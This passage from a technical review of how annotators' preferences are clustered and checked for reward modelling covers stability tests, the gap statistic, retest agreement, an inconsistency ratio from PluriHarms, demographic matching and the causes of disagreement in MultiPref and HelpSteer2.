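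Stability is still worth checking. Von Luxburg considers it clear that nobody should use a completely unstable grouping. If a person's group changes with every run, a developer can't say which reward model suits them. But instability doesn't prove that groups are absent, because there may be too few labels to place people correctly.

Noise in the labels can help distinguish groups from a continuum. People near the middle of a bell curve often change sides when their labels change, while people in two tight groups rarely do unless the noise is large. The next table compares the two cases when researchers estimate each annotator's weight separately from each half of their labels and split people at zero. In the two-group case, the groups are equal in size and everyone in a group has the same true weight.

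| Correlation between the two estimates | Index for one bell curve | Index for two tight groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

An index of 0.5 would suggest groups if the estimates' correlation were 0.7, but not if it were 0.9. With only 21 annotators, the index for a continuum at a correlation of 0.8 would vary by about 0.2 from sample to sample. That is precise enough to distinguish an index of 0.35 from one of 0.83, but with noisier labels the two cases would be indistinguishable.

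### Choosing the number of groups, including one

Stability can't show whether annotators form one group or several, because putting everyone in one group is perfectly stable whatever the data. The procedures that von Luxburg reviews start at two groups for this reason. She also points out that instability tends to rise with the number of groups even in data without clusters, so the raw scores are biased towards small numbers of groups.

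One remedy is to divide the instability by its value in reference data without clusters. People often make such data by shuffling each coordinate separately among the points. This works poorly for annotators, because if two groups differ on a single coordinate, shuffling it leaves the gap in place. Simulated annotators who share one reward function are a better reference. In von Luxburg's experience, such normalisation often made no difference, though she had not studied it thoroughly.

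The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie published in 2001, does allow for one group. Let $W_K$ be the total squared distance from annotators to their group centres with $K$ groups. The statistic compares it with the same quantity in reference data, usually points spread evenly over the range of the real ones:

$$\text{Gap}(K)=E_{\text{ref}}[\log W_K]-\log W_K$$

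The researcher chooses the smallest $K$ whose gap is at least as large as the next one's, minus an allowance for simulation error.

This works well on the bell curve. Splitting it in two leaves 36% of the variance within groups, whereas splitting an evenly spread line leaves only 25%. Adding a second group therefore helps less than it does in the reference data, so the gap falls by 0.37 and the procedure returns one group. However, the procedure misses groups that overlap. On a single dimension, two equal groups must be about three standard deviations apart before the gap rises, and that standard deviation includes the noise in the embeddings. When each person has given only 20 labels, the procedure could easily miss groups whose actual tastes are distinct.

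Held-out likelihood can test for groups of annotators without clustering noisy embeddings. The researcher fits models with one group, two groups and so on to annotators' labels on some prompts, then adds up the log probabilities each model gives to the same annotators' labels on other prompts. If the one-group model has the highest total, the test gives no evidence that dividing annotators helps. If two groups do better than one, annotators probably differ in some lasting way, but they may still lie on a continuum rather than form distinct groups.

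On the bell curve, the best division into two groups accounts for 64% of the variance, three groups for 81%, four for 88% and five for 92%. Each extra group captures some real variation, so the best number of groups depends on how many labels are available to fit the models. As the labels per person increase, the best number should keep rising for a continuum but level off for a population with a few tight groups. Researchers can also compare the group models with one in which individual weights follow a bell curve. If the bell-curve model predicts held-out labels at least as well, the data are no evidence of groups.

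### Stable groups that have nothing to do with taste

Two well-separated groups of annotators that pass all these tests may differ in a lasting characteristic other than their preferences. Resampling their labels doesn't remove such a difference.

Some annotators tend to pick whichever response comes first. If the order is random, this habit makes them look careless, because their choices often go against their own taste. If one language model's responses always come first, the habit looks like a preference for that model's style. Where the dataset records the order, researchers can give each annotator a separate term for position, $b_u$, and model the probability of choosing the first response as $\sigma\big(r_u(\text{first})-r_u(\text{second})+b_u\big)$. The order has to vary, or the model can't separate position from style.

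Careful and careless annotators can also form separate, stable groups. Among people with the same taste, careful annotators have longer embeddings, so k-means may separate them from careless ones. Fitting the groups and reward models together doesn't solve the problem, because one model can fit the careful annotators with large reward gaps while another fits the careless ones with small gaps. Researchers can check for this by scoring the same pairs of responses with both models. If both models nearly always give the higher reward to the same response, the groups differ in care rather than taste.

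Clusters can also reflect how many labels each annotator gave, because a regularization penalty pulls the embeddings of annotators with few labels towards the centre. Repeating the analysis with the same number of randomly chosen labels from each annotator would show whether the clusters depend on label counts.

Differences in prompts are harder to rule out. If some annotators ask mainly about programming and others about relationships, random halves of each person's prompts will have roughly the same mix of topics as the whole. The resulting groups could be perfectly stable even if they reflect only topic. A better test is to group annotators by their answers on one topic, group them again by their answers on another, and compare the memberships. This requires annotators who have judged enough pairs on both topics, and it will miss any preference that applies to only one topic.

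## Repeated labels, demographics and written reasons as outside checks

Resampling can show that a grouping of annotators is stable, but not what it reflects. To learn what it reflects, researchers need information that the model didn't use, such as a second label from the same annotator on the same item, demographic data, or annotators' written reasons for their choices.

### Ten people, three days later

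*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of real preference labels. Participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response in each pair drew on a profile of the participant's interests and recent life. The answer scale had five points, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

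| First answer | Pairs judged again | Same response preferred | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 | 59% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 46 | 34 | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 75 | 51 | 68% | 57% to 77% |

The intervals treat the 75 judgements as independent, but only ten people made them, so the intervals should be somewhat wider. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. The researchers decided that slight preferences were too inconsistent and tested their models only on strong ones.

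These rates are a little better than they look, because someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. People chose "about the same" for 18% of pairs in the main study, so if their second answers were unrelated to their first, they would have picked the same side about 41% of the time instead of 50%. However, the researchers used a language model to select pairs whose responses differed substantially. Ordinary preference data contains more near-ties, which would lower the rates.

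Self-agreement also limits how well any personalised model can do. Suppose people choose A or B, and give the same answer 68% of the time when they see a pair again. If all pairs are equally hard, each person picks their usual response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a perfect model of that person would predict 80% of the labels. If people are instead certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, self-agreement is still 68%, but a perfect model would predict only 68% of the labels.

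For strong preferences, the same calculation gives an accuracy ceiling between 74% and 85%. The paper's reward model, which uses one set of weights for everyone, correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences from people it had not trained on. Personal taste and everything else the model misses can therefore account for at most about 12 percentage points.

The retest can't measure persistent disagreement, which requires comparing how often people contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. Each person here judged responses written from their own memories, so nobody else could have judged those pairs in the same way. The rate from Reddit TL;DR, where labellers disagreed with each other on 28% of pairs, can't be substituted because the two tasks differ in difficulty and answer format. With that rate, people would seem to disagree with themselves more than with each other.

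### Repeats within a session

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had annotators rate the same items as one another and rate some items twice. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the two responses swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

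Of the 72 repeated ratings, 53 were identical to the first, and the rest differed by one point. Different annotators rating the same pair were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time. If annotators had matched their own earlier ratings only as often as they matched other people's, there would have been less than a 2% chance, for each kind of rating, that all 24 repeats would fall within one point. So these annotators probably had stable ways of rating similarity that differed from person to person.

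A gap of only twelve items is short, though, and some annotators may have remembered their answers. They also rated similarity rather than preference, and part of the difference between them could be that some people rarely give a 1 or a 5.

Repeated labels add little to the cost of ordinary annotation. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests repeating 5–8% of each person's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In its example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, and 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

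They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate individual consistency reliably, which is optimistic. With 20 repeats, one person's self-agreement has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch someone who answers at random on easy items, but not to rank ordinary annotators. Pooling 500 repeats across all annotators gives the average self-agreement rate to within about 2 points, enough to estimate average persistent disagreement. The example sends each item to only one annotator, so this estimate would also require sending some of the repeated items to a second person.

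A high reliability figure for a whole dataset is no substitute for repeated labels from the same person. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people want advertisements placed in AI responses, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966, which means that repeatedly splitting the data in half gave almost the same average preferences in both halves. Averages can be this stable even when individuals are inconsistent. If everybody picks the better placement 60% of the time, each person will contradict themselves on 48% of repeats, yet the vote share from 1,000 labels will have a standard error of only 1.5 percentage points.

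### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues also checked PRISM for accidental repeats, which were pairs of near-identical prompts from the same participant. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale, and found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%).

About half of those 136 pairs are not repeats. The prompts are identical in 135 of them, but the responses are also identical in only 65. The other 70 contain scores for different answers to the same question, which people are supposed to score differently.

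The problem looks worse in the paper's robustness check, where 55% of the 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold are inconsistent. PRISM participants scored between eight and nine responses per conversation, often several to one prompt, so most of these pairs are probably different answers to the same prompt. Such pairs may also explain the claim that a typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, since that figure is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%.

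When the model also had to be the same, 44 true repeats remained, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 to "non-attitudes", where someone answers without having a preference, and 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They acknowledge that these are interpretations and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

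These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often, because the search began with scores that were already far apart. The cases are also unusual, because a chatbot gives exactly the same reply twice mainly when the reply is short and formulaic. Of the 44 exchanges, 18 were greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries. A changed score also doesn't always mean a changed preference. Someone who scores two responses 60 and 40 one day and 90 and 70 the next has raised both scores by 30 points but still prefers the same response.

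### The inconsistency ratio

Few datasets contain true repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need them. They apply it to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$ in which that person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

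$$\text{ratio}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings, drawn at random}}$$

The denominator adjusts for how much of the scale each person uses. Ghafouri and colleagues read a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

But two prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. In the invented example below, two annotators each rate six harmless prompts and six about weapons, which range from a history question to a request for bomb-making instructions. Both would give the same ratings if asked again.

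| Annotator | Six harmless prompts | Six weapons prompts | Average for weapons | Ratio for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | All 0 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 50 | About 1.1 |
| Strict | All 0 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 95 | 0.03 |

The permissive annotator distinguishes carefully between the prompts but gets the ratio that is supposed to indicate random answers. An annotator who gave every weapons prompt an 80 after reading only its first word would get 0, the best possible score.

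The example also reproduces the negative correlation that Ghafouri and colleagues found between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating. In their data the correlation was −0.65, and annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points higher than the rest. They conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. It is at least as plausible that strict annotators have low ratios because their ratings bunch together near the top of the scale.

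The researchers' own regression suggests that the ratio reflects differences between themes more than differences between people. Themes account for about half of the variance left after controlling for demographics, and annotators for about 11%. One would expect this if some themes contain a wider range of prompts.

According to the paper, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The procedure in the appendix is to sample five annotators at a time, take their majority verdict with a cut-off of 50, and compare the result for all annotators with the result for each half. The verdict changed on 17 prompts with only the low-ratio half and on 11 with only the high-ratio half. In a set of 150 prompts, 17 would be 11%, and only the two counts combined would come close to 18.6%.

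Some of those verdicts would change under any filter, because small panels give unstable verdicts on prompts that divide people evenly. Repeatedly dropping a random half of the annotators would show how many change for this reason. The rest could change because the filter keeps the stricter half. If so, a developer who filtered by this ratio would discard the permissive side of a real disagreement as noise, which annotator embeddings are meant to prevent.

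A more robust finding is that the annotators' average ratios formed a continuous spread, with no gap between good and bad annotators. This holds whatever mixture of strictness, discrimination and care the ratio measures.

### Consistent answers to different questions

For a more direct test, Ghafouri and colleagues took three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. Annotators rated the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

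That person may have been reacting to the wording, but the two reactor prompts also had different averages, 79.6 and 64.7, while the averages for the other two pairs differed by about a point or less. If people had merely been erratic, their errors should have largely cancelled out for the reactor pair too. It seems more likely that many annotators saw a real difference, for instance between sabotage and a reckless engineering plan. No prompt was repeated exactly, so it is also unknown how far a slider rating would drift with the wording unchanged.

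The opposite error is harder to detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will give the same answers next month, so their disagreement counts as persistent, even though they might agree completely about which response is more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect this. They suggest interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or looking for items that people from different groups answer differently even though their overall standards are similar.

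An experiment could test more decisively whether annotators disagree because they interpret the question differently. Developers could ask half of them to pick the more helpful response, as usual, and the other half to pick the more informative one. If persistent disagreement is much lower under the narrower instruction, much of it came from differing interpretations, and better instructions would help more than personalised models.

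### Do clusters match who people are?

A cluster of annotators would be more convincing if its members also shared something that researchers had recorded separately. Deng and colleagues compared the demographics of the five k-means clusters from their sentiment dataset, the only one of their five large datasets with public demographic information. The most common traits varied from one cluster to the next, and they concluded that the embeddings reflect real demographic features.

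Even random clusters will differ somewhat in their demographics. If researchers split the dataset's 1,481 annotators at random into five equal clusters and compared each cluster with the whole sample on 20 traits, such as age bands and regions, about five of the 100 comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% level. If 30% of people had each trait, the largest gap would typically be 6 or 7 percentage points, which is enough for researchers to describe a cluster's "typical member" based on differences that are due to chance.

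The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here means requiring a p-value below 0.0005. When traits overlap, as age and retirement do, a shuffle test is less likely to miss real differences. Researchers keep the clusters fixed, shuffle complete demographic profiles among the annotators, and record the largest gap each time. The largest gap in the real data should exceed at least 95% of these recorded gaps.

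A fresh sample is better still, because it also accounts for analysis choices that are hard to count, such as the number of clusters or how to divide ages into bands. Researchers could explore half the annotators freely and write down one prediction, say that cluster 3 contains more people over 70. They would then assign the other half to the existing clusters and test only that prediction.

Deng and colleagues formed the clusters without using demographics, so a match between the two would not be circular. Random clusters have no built-in tendency to produce one.

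Even a confirmed match between clusters and demographics might only reflect how people use the sentiment scale. If older annotators avoided the extremes, a cluster could have an unusual age profile even though older and younger annotators agreed about which texts were more positive.

Demographics would be more useful if they predicted the labels of people the model had never seen. Deng and colleagues' embeddings did badly with such people. With BERT base on the sentiment dataset, accuracy for new annotators was 43.9% from the text alone, 40.8% after adding the learned annotator embeddings, and 37.0% after adding the label averages that had formed the clusters. Deng and colleagues didn't try assigning new people to clusters by age or region, which would have tested whether the demographic match helped predict labels.

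Research on other subjective tasks suggests that the gains from using demographic information would be small. Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier reported in 2024 that demographic, social and behavioural variables explained less than 10% of the variance in labels in existing datasets. In 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues gave a toxicity classifier separate layers for demographic groups and found that it did not predict individual labels significantly better.

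However, demographics that explain 10% of the total variance may explain a larger share of the persistent disagreement between people. Suppose a pair of responses divides people evenly, and each person who labels it twice gives different answers 32% of the time. Persistent disagreement is then 0.36 out of a total variance of 1, so demographics that explained 0.10 would account for more than a quarter of it. Without repeated labels, researchers can't tell whether demographics are a weak predictor or a good predictor of noisy answers.

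Preference groups could still be real even if they didn't match demographics. People who like terse answers, for example, may come from every country and age group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, but that ratio measures how people spread their ratings, not which response they would choose.

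### Recognising people by their explanations

In the study of written explanations described earlier, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of four people had labelled and explained a pair of sentences. The task was natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given a single annotation, a classifier identified the right person 57.3% of the time. Averaging the embeddings of 50 annotations by the same person raised accuracy to 96.4%.

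Averaging works because it cancels out the content of individual items and preserves a person's habits, so even a slight habit can become conspicuous. Suppose two people differ by half a standard deviation in one feature, such as the length of their explanations. A classifier could identify the writer of a single explanation 60% of the time. Averaging 50 explanations reduces the random variation about sevenfold and raises accuracy to 96%, although the difference between the two people hasn't changed.

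The score is also less precise than you'd expect from the number of tests, because the test groups overlapped heavily. The researchers tested 160 groups of 50 annotations per person, but drew them from answers to only 250 items. The experiment also had only four annotators, so it can't show whether people in general fall into types.

Two annotators could choose the same response on every pair and still be easy to tell apart by their explanations, because one writes "I think this might be clearer" and the other writes "clearer". Annotator 0 wrote the longest explanations on average, and annotator 2 used the most words like "might" and "could" and referred to themselves most often. Simple features like these identified the writer of a single explanation 50.2% of the time.

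In another part of the study, the researchers trained language models to imitate a particular annotator by contrasting that person's explanations with other people's. On the inference task, they mainly contrasted explanations from people who had given the same label, so the model had to learn from how each person explained a shared decision. The training made the imitations easier to recognise.

The four annotators also differed in their decisions. Annotator 2 chose "neutral" most often, annotator 3 chose "contradiction" most often, and pairwise agreement was moderate (kappa 0.31 to 0.41). The classifier's input text included the label, so these tendencies may have contributed to its accuracy. But a tendency to answer "neutral" could reflect a stricter reading of the instructions, and it has no obvious counterpart in a choice between two AI responses.

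Written reasons would be more informative if they were used to predict new choices. For example, researchers could check whether an annotator who often writes that a response is too long chooses the shorter response on new pairs more often than other people do. They could also predict each annotator's held-out choices from that person's own reasons, then from another annotator's. If the person's own reasons gave better predictions, that would connect the writing to a preference. If people know and report why they chose as they did, reasons could also separate cases that labels can't, such as the pair on which Dev wanted more detail and the pair he misread.

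### Which disagreements could last

The causes of disagreement suggest where to look for lasting groups. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories, and a disagreement could belong to more than one. HelpSteer2 is a dataset of 12,000 pairs in which three to five people scored each response for helpfulness. The last column of the table is an inference from the descriptions, because the percentages count pairs of responses and don't track individual people across pairs.

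| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Could it divide people into lasting groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Yes, if the same people want brevity on most topics |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Yes, for the same reason |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Perhaps within a subject, since a nurse may want technical answers only about medicine |
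| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Perhaps, but taste in poems may not carry over to stories |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Yes, but only on sensitive prompts |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Unclear |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% | Yes, if it reflects moral or political views |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Perhaps |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% | Probably not, since each prompt is ambiguous in its own way |
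| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Yes, but by knowledge or care rather than taste |

Length and format are the best candidates because they are common and apply to nearly every prompt. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding that their annotators differed most over lists and paragraphs. But the table does not imply a gap between people who like lists and people who don't.

Refusals are more likely to divide people sharply, since views about what an AI should refuse may depend on moral or political beliefs. But a model would need each annotator's labels on many sensitive prompts to detect such a division, and HelpSteer2 seems to have few disagreements about refusals.

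The percentages depend on researchers' judgement. Three authors separately classified 50 new disagreements from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. Inferring the cause of a disagreement from the responses is also risky, because most pairs differ in length and many differ in format, including pairs on which everyone agrees. Classifying a sample of unanimous pairs in the same way would show which features are more common where people disagree.

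Annotators can disagree consistently because some of them miss errors. If some check facts or run the code and others don't, they will disagree in the same direction on pair after pair. They will form stable groups, personalised predictions will beat a shared model's, and the disagreement will persist when they label the same pairs again. Annotators who missed an error would probably change their minds once they saw it, so pointing it out and asking again would distinguish them from annotators who noticed it and preferred the response anyway.
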